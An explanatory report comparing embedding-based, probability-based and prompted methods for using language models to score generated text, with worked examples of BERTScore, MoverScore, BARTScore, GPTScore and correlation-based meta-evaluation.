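# Using large language models as judges of generated text: embedding, probability and output-based approaches compared

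## What a language model offers to someone who wants to score a text

Large language models write more summaries, translations, answers and computer code than any group of people could read. Anyone who builds or buys such a model still needs to know how good its writing is. Human readers remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive, so for more than twenty years researchers have looked for automatic scores that could substitute for their judgments. The most recent candidate is a score from a language model. This report calls that model the judge and the text it scores the response. The judge's role is separate from that of the model that wrote the response, even when a developer uses the same model for both.

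An evaluator can get a score from a language model in several ways, because the model computes more than the words it outputs. It turns the text into long lists of numbers and uses them to calculate how probable each next word is. The evaluator can derive a score from the lists or the probabilities, or can ask the model to assess the text and read its reply.

### Why counting shared words is not enough

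Older automatic scores compare a response with a reference answer, usually written by a person. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of the response's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four consecutive words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the response is too short. ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them, and combines the fraction of the response and the fraction of the reference that this series covers.

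Neither metric measures meaning. The chapter *Machine Translation* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) reproduces the reference "the weather is cold today" and the response "it is freezing today". A reader would accept one in place of the other, but they share only the words "is" and "today" and no run of two words. BLEU for this sentence alone is zero, because it is a geometric mean and one of its terms is zero. ROUGE-L counts the shared sequence "is … today", which covers two of the response's four words and two of the reference's five, and gives about 0.44. The response "the weather is warm today" would be false, yet its ROUGE-L score is 0.8.

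Overlap metrics still have uses. BLEU pools its counts over a whole collection of sentences, which reduces the effect of such accidents. The same *Machine Translation* chapter reports that chrF, a similar metric that counts runs of characters, correlates very well with human judgments in many languages. The chapter recommends these metrics mainly for measuring changes to a single system, where the style of wording stays roughly constant. They are much less reliable for comparing systems that phrase things differently.

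Overlap metrics also need a reference for every item, which makes them reference-based. A reference-free method scores a response from the response itself and, usually, the input that prompted it, such as the source document of a summary. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes three problems with references: people have to write and check them, many tasks allow a large number of equally good answers, and poor references produce poor scores. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges for programming tasks, found that many of the reference summaries in CodeXGLUE, a widely used dataset, were wrong. The researchers had to choose their test items again by hand. But Ito and colleagues also point out that many reference-free methods need training data, often human ratings.

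### From token to text

Following a short text through a model helps show what else it offers. Calvin University's teaching notebook, *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, does this with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by present standards. The text is "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her", which stops just before the word that should come next.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This text has ten, and each has a number in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries: "Alice" is 14862, the comma is 11, and "my" is 616 both times it occurs. The model then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The two occurrences of "my" therefore have slightly different vectors when they enter the first layer.

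GPT-2 has twelve layers, and each one revises every token's vector. A vector at any stage of this process is a hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the revision as a sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward term transforms each position separately. Because each layer adds to the existing vector, the vector for "mother" gradually picks up information about whose mother it is and what sort of sentence the word is in. The notebook ends up with 13 sets of hidden states for its ten tokens, including the input vectors. *Transformers*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, explains that a hidden state mostly represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the next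 token near the top. Someone who wants to compare the meanings of two texts therefore has to decide which layer to use.

At the top, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

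In Jurafsky and Martin's example, an imagined model continues the phrase "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A chatbot writes all its text by repeatedly computing such probabilities, choosing a token either at random according to them or by taking the most likely one, and appending it to the text. If the model in the example appends "all", the next token is "the" with probability 0.77 and "your" with probability 0.17.

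The same numbers can score a text that somebody else wrote. Nothing has to be drawn: the evaluator feeds the finished text in and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually follows. Because products of many probabilities become minute, people work with logarithms, and Wang and colleagues give the usual formula as an average over the response's *n* tokens:

log p(response | input) = (1/*n*) × Σ log p(token *k* | input, tokens before *k*)

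For the continuation "all the", the two natural logarithms are −0.82 and −0.26, which average −0.54. For "all your", they are −0.82 and −1.77, which average −1.30. The average for "all the" is closer to zero, so it is the better text by this measure. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so without dividing by *n*, a long response would score lower than a short one merely because of its length.

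GPT-2, later GPT models, Claude and Llama are all decoders. A decoder works from left to right, so the hidden state at the first "my" in the notebook's sentence can reflect "Alice is" but nothing about the aunt or the mother. The other design that matters for scoring is the encoder, and BERT is the best-known example. Developers train most encoders by hiding words in a text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin). An encoder produces a vector for each token. These vectors draw on the whole sentence, which suits comparison, but an encoder has no left-to-right loop, so it can't provide the probability of a response or a written opinion. A third design, the encoder-decoder, uses an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output.

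### Three places to take a score

The path from token to text has three points at which an evaluator can stop and take a score.

The earliest of these is the model's hidden states, which are vectors. An embedding-based method computes them for the response and for a reference, then measures how similar they are, typically by the cosine of the angle between them. The method is attractive because words with similar meanings, such as "cold" and "freezing", may have similar vectors even when they share no letters.

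A probability-based method scores a response by its log-probability, calculated as above, on the assumption that a good model assigns high probability to good text. The evaluator chooses what to put before the response, which may be the original instruction, a reference, a description of the quality being scored, or nothing.

A language model's final output is the text it writes. An output-based method puts the response into a prompt, asks the judge for a verdict such as a mark from 1 to 5, and extracts the mark from the judge's answer. This works because language models predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the most likely continuation of the question "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" is "Charles" and then "Darwin", because the training data contain so many questions followed by their answers. Developers then train models further on instructions paired with suitable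 replies. The judge can therefore respond to a request for a mark as it would to other questions.

Output-based methods use the tokens the judge produces, while probability-based methods use the probabilities it assigns to tokens it did not produce. The two are easy to confuse because both rest on next-token probabilities, but a response that is correct and oddly phrased can be improbable and still receive a high mark. An evaluator who asks for a verdict does not have to wait for the written answer. A judge that is about to print "4" has also computed probabilities for "3" and "5", along with the hidden states used to compute them, and two recent approaches use these instead of the printed digit.

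The division into embedding-based, probability-based and output-based methods, according to the feature of the model each one uses, comes from Wang and colleagues. They adapted it from *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the wider field of natural language generation (NLG). The survey groups embeddings and probabilities together as metrics derived from a language model, and separates them from prompting, where the evaluator puts the request into words. Fine-tuning a model on evaluation data and sharing the evaluation between people and models are two further categories. Wang and colleagues split the derived metrics in two and group fine-tuned judges with prompted ones, since both give their verdicts as text.

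Gao and colleagues' arrangement distinguishes by-products that people have chosen to interpret as quality, such as similarities and log-probabilities, from the answers of a judge prompted with the actual question. Sorting by feature is more useful in practice because it shows what access to the judge a method requires, and providers of closed models often withhold hidden states and probabilities.

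The division into three approaches is more settled than the terms used for them. Wang and colleagues apply "LLM-as-a-judge" to all three. Ito and colleagues use it only for judges that give their results as text, and treat scoring by probability under another heading. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, likewise use "judge" to mean a model that assigns scores, ranks candidates or selects the best, and describe the well-known embedding and probability metrics as forerunners built on small models. A claim that "LLM judges" agree well with people may therefore apply only to output-based methods, and in recent papers it usually does.

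Li and colleagues also distinguish between judging one response at a time (point-wise), two together (pair-wise) and a longer list (list-wise). Only prompting lets the model compare two responses directly. With embeddings or log-probabilities, the evaluator has to score each response separately and then compare the scores.

### Checking a judge against people

The standard way to check whether a judge's scores are worth having is meta-evaluation, in which people and the judge score the same responses and researchers measure how well the two sets of scores match. Wang and colleagues used 450 responses from code-writing models, and two human raters scored each one from 1 to 5. Output-based judges came closest to the human scores on two of the three tasks.

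The raw scores do not share a scale. An embedding similarity usually falls between 0 and 1, a log-probability anywhere below 0, and a prompted mark between 1 and 5 or 1 and 10. Researchers therefore mostly report correlations, which ignore the units and run from −1 to 1:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight-line relation to the human scores.
- Spearman correlation replaces both sets of scores with ranks and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks.
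- Kendall correlation looks at every pair of responses and subtracts the share that judge and people order oppositely from the share that they order alike (a common version, tau-b, corrects for ties).

The choice of correlation coefficient can matter. Suppose people give four responses the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.99. The judge ranks the responses in the same order as people do, so the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.81 because the last score is so far from the others.

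When people have stated preferences instead of giving marks, the natural measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response that people preferred. This measure also works for a judge that scores one response at a time if the higher score counts as its preference, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes. That benchmark shows each pair to a pairwise judge in both orders and averages the results, because some judges favour the first answer they see and others favour the second.

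A high correlation with human scores does not show that a judge gives the same scores as people. A judge that always scores one point too high correlates perfectly with people but never gives the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which reports a median correlation of 0.69 between judges and experts over 13 studies, warns against treating correlation and agreement as the same thing for this reason. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on both. It found that 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also reached the top tier on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same label beyond what chance would produce.

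People also disagree with one another, and a judge's agreement figures mean little until we know by how much. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that two people comparing a pair of responses reach the same verdict about 63% of the time if ties count as a verdict, and about 81% if they do not. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, uses these numbers as its benchmark for comparison. The two raters in Wang and colleagues had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 for translating code between programming languages, 0.80 for generating code and 0.74 for summarising it. A judge that reaches 0.74 would be doing about as well as a second person on summarising and noticeably worse on translating. A good judge could still correlate more closely with the average of the two raters than they do with each other, because the average is steadier than either rater's scores alone.

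## The case for comparing embeddings

Embedding-based metrics compare a response with a reference, as BLEU and ROUGE do, but they look for similar vectors instead of identical words. The best known is BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019). The paper that introduced it uses the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first sentence repeats the reference's opening words, even though the second is closer in meaning. BERTScore can match "imported cars" with "foreign cars" because their vectors are close.

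Because BERT's vectors draw on the whole sentence, they also carry some information about word order. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. ROUGE-L scored 0.74 and BERTScore 0.76 on ordinary pairs of questions. On pairs with swapped words, ROUGE-L fell to 0.54 and BERTScore to 0.69.

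Comparing embeddings also has practical advantages. An encoder reads a text in one pass, whereas a model that writes a verdict needs another pass for each token it writes, as Zhou, Alon and colleagues point out in *CodeBERTScore* (2023). Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translations in 15.6 seconds on one graphics card of the time, compared with 5.4 seconds for a common BLEU program. The method needs no prompt, and the same model with the same settings returns the same score for the same text. The calculation is also differentiable, so developers can use it directly as a training objective.

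### BERTScore step by step

The judge, usually an encoder, turns the response and the reference into token vectors separately. BERTScore then computes the cosine of the angle between each response vector and each reference vector:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The results fill a matrix with one row per response token and one column per reference token. For a response of two tokens and a reference of three, it might look like this:

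| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Response token 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best match | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |

The matching is greedy: each token takes its most similar counterpart in the other text, even if another token has already taken it. Three numbers follow from the best matches:

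- Precision is the average over the response's tokens: (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.
- Recall is the average over the reference's tokens: (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.70.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.85 × 0.70 / (0.85 + 0.70) ≈ 0.77.

Every token in this response has a good match in the reference, but the response lacks what the middle reference token contributed, and this lowers recall but not precision. Precision and recall can reflect different qualities. When Zhang and colleagues compared them with human ratings of shortened texts, recall correlated best with the ratings for preserved meaning (0.64) and precision with the ratings for grammar (0.47). They recommend F1 for translation because it was the most reliable across settings.

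A plain average treats a missing "the" as seriously as a missing "Hungary". BERTScore therefore has an optional weighting by inverse document frequency (idf), which counts rare tokens more:

idf(token) = −log(share of reference sentences that contain the token)

Suppose the middle reference token occurs in half of all references and the other two in one per cent each. With natural logarithms, the middle token has a weight of 0.69 and the others 4.61, and recall rises from 0.70 to 0.82. If the frequencies are swapped, so that the middle token is the rare one, recall falls to 0.50. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on image captions, the weighting raised the correlation of recall with human judgments from 0.89 to 0.92. In translation it sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all.

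The evaluator also has to choose a layer of the model. For all twelve models that Zhang and colleagues tuned, a layer before the last worked best. It was the ninth of 12 for the basic BERT model and the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large, which they recommend for English. Scores from different layers or models are not comparable, so a BERTScore is repeatable only if the evaluator reports both.

Raw scores also crowd together near the top of the scale, because even unrelated texts have fairly similar vectors. Zhou and colleagues found that random pairs of unrelated Java programs score 0.78 on average. The usual remedy subtracts this baseline *b*:

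rescaled score = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

With a baseline of 0.78, a raw score of 0.89 becomes 0.50. The order of the responses stays the same, and the numbers are easier to read.

### Transport costs, and a version for code

Greedy matching lets several tokens share one counterpart. *MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with a transport problem. Each text has a total weight of 1, spread over its tokens according to their idf. Moving weight from a response token to a reference token contributes the amount moved times the distance between their vectors. The metric uses the plan with the smallest total that moves all of the response's weight and gives each reference token exactly its share.

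This example reuses the similarity matrix above, with equal weights within each text and 1 − similarity as the distance (MoverScore itself uses the straight-line distance between vectors). Each response token starts with a weight of 1/2, and each reference token must receive 1/3. The plan with the smallest total weighted distance moves 1/3 from the first response token to the first reference token and 1/3 from the second response token to the third reference token. The remaining 1/6 from each response token goes to the middle reference token. That total is 0.1/3 + 0.2/3 + 0.7/6 + 0.6/6 ≈ 0.32, and about two thirds of it comes from the middle reference token, which neither response token closely resembles.

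The transport method mattered much less than the word vectors it was used with. Across seven language pairs, Zhao and colleagues' best version had an average correlation of 0.743 with human ratings of translations, against 0.719 for BERTScore. But that version also combined several of BERT's layers and used a BERT further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When Zhang and colleagues gave greedy matching the same improvements, it came within 0.01 of the word-by-word transport method on every language pair, and neither was consistently ahead. By contrast, transport's average correlation rose from 0.471 with word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, to 0.725 with ordinary BERT vectors.

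CodeBERTScore keeps the greedy matching and adapts the rest to computer programs. Zhou and colleagues trained separate versions of CodeBERT, an encoder for code, on Python, Java, JavaScript, C and C++. The judge reads the programmer's instruction together with the code, so that the instruction influences the code's vectors, but the instruction's own tokens take no part in the matching. Punctuation is also left out, apart from arithmetic operators. For predicting whether code works, Zhou and colleagues use F3 in place of F1, which treats recall as three times as important as precision:

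F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

In the example above, F3 is about 0.71, close to the recall of 0.70. The reason for comparing embeddings is easy to see in code, where `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5` both compute a square root but share only the token "x". On Python snippets graded by experienced developers, CodeBERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.517 with their grades, compared with 0.470 for chrF, the best overlap metric. Its lead mostly disappeared when the standard was whether the code passed its tests. By that standard, METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and shared word stems, did slightly better than CodeBERTScore in Java and JavaScript and slightly worse in Python.

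### One vector for a whole text

A simpler method reduces each text to a single vector, often the average of its token vectors, and compares the two vectors by cosine similarity. This loses detail. In Zhao and colleagues' translation tests, whole-sentence vectors reached 0.667, while word-by-word transport reached 0.743. But the two texts no longer have to correspond token by token, and the second text doesn't have to be a reference answer. Ito and colleagues describe metrics that compare a translation directly with its source sentence, or a caption with its image. Such metrics need a model that places matching items close together, and multilingual BERT, for example, does not align its languages well without a correction.

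The answer-relevance score in Ragas avoids the reference in a more roundabout way. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed it for systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. A language model reads only the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. An embedding model turns these and the user's real question into vectors, and the score is the average cosine:

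answer relevance = (1/*n*) × Σ cos(real question, generated question *i*)

If a user asks when a bridge opened and the answer describes its architect, the questions generated from that answer will be about the architect, and the score will be low. Es and colleagues state that the score ignores factual accuracy. An answer with the wrong year would lead to the same question as an answer with the right year, so it would score just as well.

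To test the score, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, once normally and once with an instruction to be incomplete, and asked people which answer was more relevant. The Ragas score agreed with them in 78% of cases, compared with 52% when ChatGPT marked each answer from 0 to 10 and 40% when it chose between the two. Those ChatGPT baselines used a 2023 model. *ARES* (2023) trained separate judge models for the task and beat Ragas on answer relevance by an average of 14.4 percentage points. The Ragas method is still in use, and *ragR* (2026) provides it for the programming language R. But it lacks some of the practical advantages of embeddings, since someone has to write a prompt for the question generator, and the generator may write different questions on a second run.

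### Whether a stronger model helps

Zhou and colleagues expected CodeBERTScore to improve as stronger models appeared. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on French speech recognition. People had seen a correct transcript and two faulty automatic ones, and had chosen the better of the two. The researchers computed whole-text vectors with 24 models, from CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They then counted how often people had chosen the transcript that was closer to the correct one. When all the annotators agreed, counting wrong words matched their choice 63% of the time and counting wrong characters 77%.

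The table gives their results for six general-purpose models, using the average of the last layer's vectors. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The right-hand column shows how often the same model agreed with people when prompted to choose a transcript.

| Model | Embedding similarity | Prompted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83% | 59% |
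| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68% | 92% |

The model that chose best when prompted had the worst-performing embeddings of the six, worse than counting characters. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues point out that learning to predict the next token does not specifically train these models to summarise a sentence in a vector. The large models might have done better with embeddings from another layer, since the best layer varied between models without a clear pattern.

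Training a model for comparison did help. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a version of Qwen3 made to produce embeddings, reached 89%, and Sentence-CamemBERT-Large, a much smaller encoder trained to compare sentences, reached 90%. But the same kind of training made the smaller CamemBERT worse when the researchers used it for BERTScore. The evidence comes from short transcripts in one language, so it may not apply to long chatbot answers. Still, it fits the MoverScore results, where most of the gains came from better vectors, and it suggests choosing a model for its embedding training rather than its general ability.

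### Different facts, similar vectors

A word's vector reflects the contexts in which the word appears, so "Monday" and "Tuesday", which appear in similar contexts, have similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues, who developed BERTScore, ranked 560 translations from German by human score and by BERTScore. One translation that moved the closing of a border from Monday to Tuesday ranked 413th by human score and 135th by BERTScore. Another, which said that jobseekers lacked English where the reference said German, ranked 558th by human score and 131st by BERTScore. BERTScore also ranked a translation too low when it placed "about 1,80 metres" 551st as a match for "about 5ft 11in", although that translation ranked 124th by human score. BLEU did little better, ranking it 528th.

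Zhao and colleagues found that no metric they tested, including MoverScore, reached even a moderate correlation with human ratings on short replies from dialogue systems. They suggested that the embedding vectors poorly represent numbers and names, such as those of hotels and places.

Embedding similarity can also fail to reflect negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars, identical except that one says funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96. When the researchers negated one of the sentences, the similarity rose to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this problem partly to researchers defining similarity mainly by topic. This matters because developers also use such similarities to decide whether an answer is correct.

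Averaging over tokens dilutes any difference the vectors capture. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, of which 19 match at 0.95 and one, a wrong date, matches at 0.85. Precision is then 0.945, and a perfect match on the date would raise it only to about 0.95.

Scores based on comparing embeddings are often too high. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal text, found that BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings among the metrics it compared, but rated texts higher than people did in 82% of cases. The paper describes this error as worse than rating too low, because it lets bad simplifications through. On open questions from Greek school examinations, *Pass or Fail?* (2026) reports average BERTScores between 64% and 71% for every model. On one set of exams, Llama-8B got 66% from BERTScore and 31% from a prompted judge.

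Rescaling partly addresses the narrow range of scores. That range may not matter much for ranking systems, though it matters more for deciding whether an answer is good enough. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored 32 configurations of story-writing systems on a ten-point scale. BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08 and a prompted judge from 3.30 to 9.39, but their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.70.

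### Good answers that do not resemble the reference

Wang and colleagues note that BERTScore still measures resemblance to a reference, and Gao and colleagues add that it cannot run without one. It handles changes in wording better than changes in sentence structure. For the reference "Currently the majority of staff are men", one system produced "At the moment the men predominate among the staff". People ranked this 77th of the 560 translations, while BERTScore ranked it 525th.

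For longer answers, comparing whole-text embeddings can work less well than counting matching words. *BenGER* (2026) compared metrics with human grades on 45 solutions to problems in German law. BLEU correlated with the grades at 0.70 and sentence-embedding similarity at 0.32, though MoverScore did not have this weakness. The graders worked from a rubric based on the reference solution, which should have favoured every metric that measures resemblance to it. Embedding similarity probably did worse because all solutions to one legal problem share a subject, so their whole-text vectors are close together, while the exact legal terms show who found the relevant rules.

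The standard reply is to collect several references, score the response against each and keep the highest score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which applies BERTScore to reviews of scientific papers, explains that a response then gets credit for matching any valid reference and isn't penalized for differing from the others. Zhang and colleagues did the same with image captions, using about five references per image. Recall had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgments, while precision had −0.11 and F1 had 0.32. Perhaps good captions mention details that none of the references includes, and precision penalizes them for it. An evaluator who had used only F1, the recommended score, would have concluded that the method fails on captions.

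Adding references takes more human work and helps with only one of the two kinds of error. Because only the highest score is kept, an extra reference can raise a response's score but never lower it. This helps correct answers in unusual words, but it also raises the scores of wrong answers whose embeddings happen to be close to the new reference.

*BALSAM* (2025), a test of Arabic language models, used a language model to extract the answer from each response before scoring, which generally improved BERTScore's correlation with human judgments. BERTScore did better than BLEU and ROUGE in this test, but its average correlation remained low.

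Training a model on human ratings can teach it which small differences matter. *JUDGEBERT* trained a metric this way and found that it correlated with human ratings better than any of the ready-made metrics tested. A variant that takes less compute leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small probe on its hidden states. Both methods need labelled examples, which BERTScore was designed not to need.

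## The case for scoring a text by its probability

BERTScore and related metrics use a language model's hidden states but not its prediction layer, which converts those states into probabilities for the next token. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) object to this omission in *BARTScore* because developers train these models specifically to predict text.

Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, most of which people wrote. If that text is mostly grammatical, coherent and accurate, the model should give good text a higher probability than bad text. Scoring by probability needs no human ratings and adds no parameters to the model. It also doesn't depend on the model's skill at answering questions about a text, which may be much weaker than its skill at predicting text.

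### What one improbable token does

The usual score is the mean log-probability of the response's tokens given a condition, which is whatever the evaluator puts before the response. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, and the mean is about −0.77. Suppose also that the middle token is a number, and that a wrong number in its place has a probability of 0.01. Its logarithm is −4.61, so the mean falls to about −1.84. (A real model would also recompute the third probability, because the third token now follows a different number.) Researchers often report the score as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of minus the mean, so lower is better. In this example, the wrong number raises perplexity from 2.2 to 6.3.

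One improbable token can move the mean this far because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. In a response of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, reducing one token's probability to 0.01 still lowers the mean from −0.69 to −0.89. In the BERTScore example, by contrast, a wrong date hardly changed the average similarity.

Unusual wording has the same effect as an error, though. If the number is right but the response opens with a word with a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.5, the mean is again −1.84.

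### Testing a model without asking it anything

The best-known evidence that a model's probabilities can contain information that its answers lack comes from linguistics. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned a regularity of English. To test subject-verb agreement, a researcher can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable next than "is". Or the researcher can quote those words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

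Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models. Three were versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were:

- predicting the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and of 222 news passages from March 2023, which were almost certainly too recent to be in the training data
- choosing the more plausible of two endings, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview"
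- assessing single sentences such as "Every child have studied", where the prompts asked for "Yes" or "No"
- choosing between such a sentence and its correct twin, where the prompts asked for "1" or "2"

For the last two tasks, the direct method checked whether the correct sentence had the higher probability. This method did best in nearly every comparison, with a few exceptions such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better when prompted to do so. Models that did better than chance at assessing sentences also answered more accurately when the prompt showed both sentences. The prompted results matched the direct ones less closely as the task moved further from predicting the next word.

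Hu and Levy relate this to linguists' distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, which can fall short of it. On this view, a model's probabilities show its competence and its replies show its performance, so a wrong reply is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. They do not reject prompting, which can handle questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities.

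The study is less directly about judging than its title suggests. Its prompted results were also probabilities, of answers such as "Yes" and "1", so it compared the probability of a text with the probability of a verdict on it and did not test written verdicts. The models were small or old by present standards, and Hu and Levy left out chat models because OpenAI did not release their token probabilities.

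Later research mostly supports the finding for small models. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) says that direct probabilities tend to do better in smaller models, while prompting improves in larger ones. It argues that answering a question about language adds a task to using the language, and that a small model may fail only at the added task. It treats the two methods as complementary. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inference, such as concluding from "some students passed" that not all of them did. Prompting was more accurate than direct probability for all but a few models, which were again small Flan-T5 models.

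Some questions cannot be answered by measuring the probability of a text. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studied sentences in which "he" could mean either John or Bill. The probability of "he" is the same for both readings, so the researchers had to ask the model which man it meant. Even so, *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites the original finding as the reason for measuring token probabilities instead of prompting for evaluations.

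### What comes before the response

Hu and Levy's sentences stood alone, but a response usually answers something. The choice of condition decides which quality the probability reflects. Yuan and colleagues' BARTScore, the first widely used metric of this kind, has versions for the first three rows of this table:

| Condition | Text whose tokens are scored | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
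| Source | Response | The response follows from the source |
| Reference | Response | The response adds little that the reference does not support |
| Response | Reference | The response covers what the reference contains |
| Nothing | Response | The response resembles the training text |

The second and third rows correspond to precision and recall. Suppose a reference says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cost twice its budget, and the response mentions only the opening. Every token of the response is easy to predict from the reference, so precision is high. Recall is lower because the reference is harder to predict from a response that never mentions the budget. BARTScore also has a combined version, which is the arithmetic mean of the two scores.

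Another advantage of scoring the reference is that every response to a question gets an average over the same tokens, so neither the response's length nor its wording enters the average directly. When a text is scored without a condition, the score doesn't depend on the question, so a fluent answer to a different question would score just as well.

BART is an encoder-decoder, so its encoder reads the condition and its decoder scores the text. Yuan and colleagues tried giving rare words more weight and ignoring very common words, but neither worked better than weighting all tokens equally. In some tests, it did help to train BART further on news summaries and then on 30,000 paraphrases; the paraphrase training took less than an hour. Adding a short phrase, such as "in other words", between the two texts also helped in some tests. For translations from German, the phrase "such as" raised the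 correlation with human judgments by three percentage points. Small changes in the condition can therefore affect the score even when they add no information about quality. BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 test settings.

In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) use the prompt to specify the quality they want to measure. To score a summary for fluency, they give the model an instruction to generate a fluent and grammatical summary, followed by the source text, the abbreviation "Tl;dr" and the summary. The score is the log-probability of the summary's tokens given the text before them. To score another quality, the evaluator changes only the instruction. Fu and colleagues defined 22 qualities this way, from factuality to likeability, and tested 19 models with 80 million to 175 billion parameters. Because the evaluator instructs the model to write a good text rather than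 judge one, GPTScore remains a probability-based method despite its prompt.

The name GPTScore can refer to more than one calculation. According to Wang and colleagues, the formula in the GPTScore paper gives the probability of the response given the source and the quality description, while the published code takes the harmonic mean of two log-probabilities, that of the response given a reference and that of the reference given the response. Wang and colleagues followed the code but added the source to both conditions as a compromise.

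The harmonic mean of two positive numbers, such as BERTScore's precision and recall, is closer to the worse result. Log-probabilities are negative, so their harmonic mean is closer to the better result, and a good score in one direction can hide a poor score in the other. For example, if the scores are −0.5 and −2.0, the harmonic mean is −0.80, while the arithmetic mean is −1.25. Anyone comparing two published GPTScore results needs to know which formula each study used.

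### Scoring a change in probability

A correct but rare word lowers a text's plain log-probability, whatever the text is conditioned on. An evaluator can get around this by measuring how much the probability changes when the conditioning text changes. *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) introduces FFLM, a metric that combines three such differences to check whether a summary is faithful to its source.

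The simplest measure is the log-probability of the summary given the source minus its log-probability without the source. Suppose "Hungary" has a probability of 0.001 without the source and 0.4 with it. The difference is log(0.4/0.001), or about 6. A common word such as "the" might go from 0.5 to 0.6, a difference of 0.18. "Hungary" therefore adds far more to the score than "the" because the source supports it, even though "the" is still the more probable word given the source.

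FFLM's second difference reverses this by measuring how much more probable the source becomes after the summary. For the third, the evaluator places a copy of the summary in front of the source and subtracts the summary's resulting log-probability from its log-probability given the source alone. The copy makes almost any token easy to predict. If the source already supported a token, its probability might rise from 0.6 to 0.8, a difference of −0.29. An invented name might go from 0.01 to 0.7, a difference of −4.2. A strongly negative result indicates content that the source does not contain.

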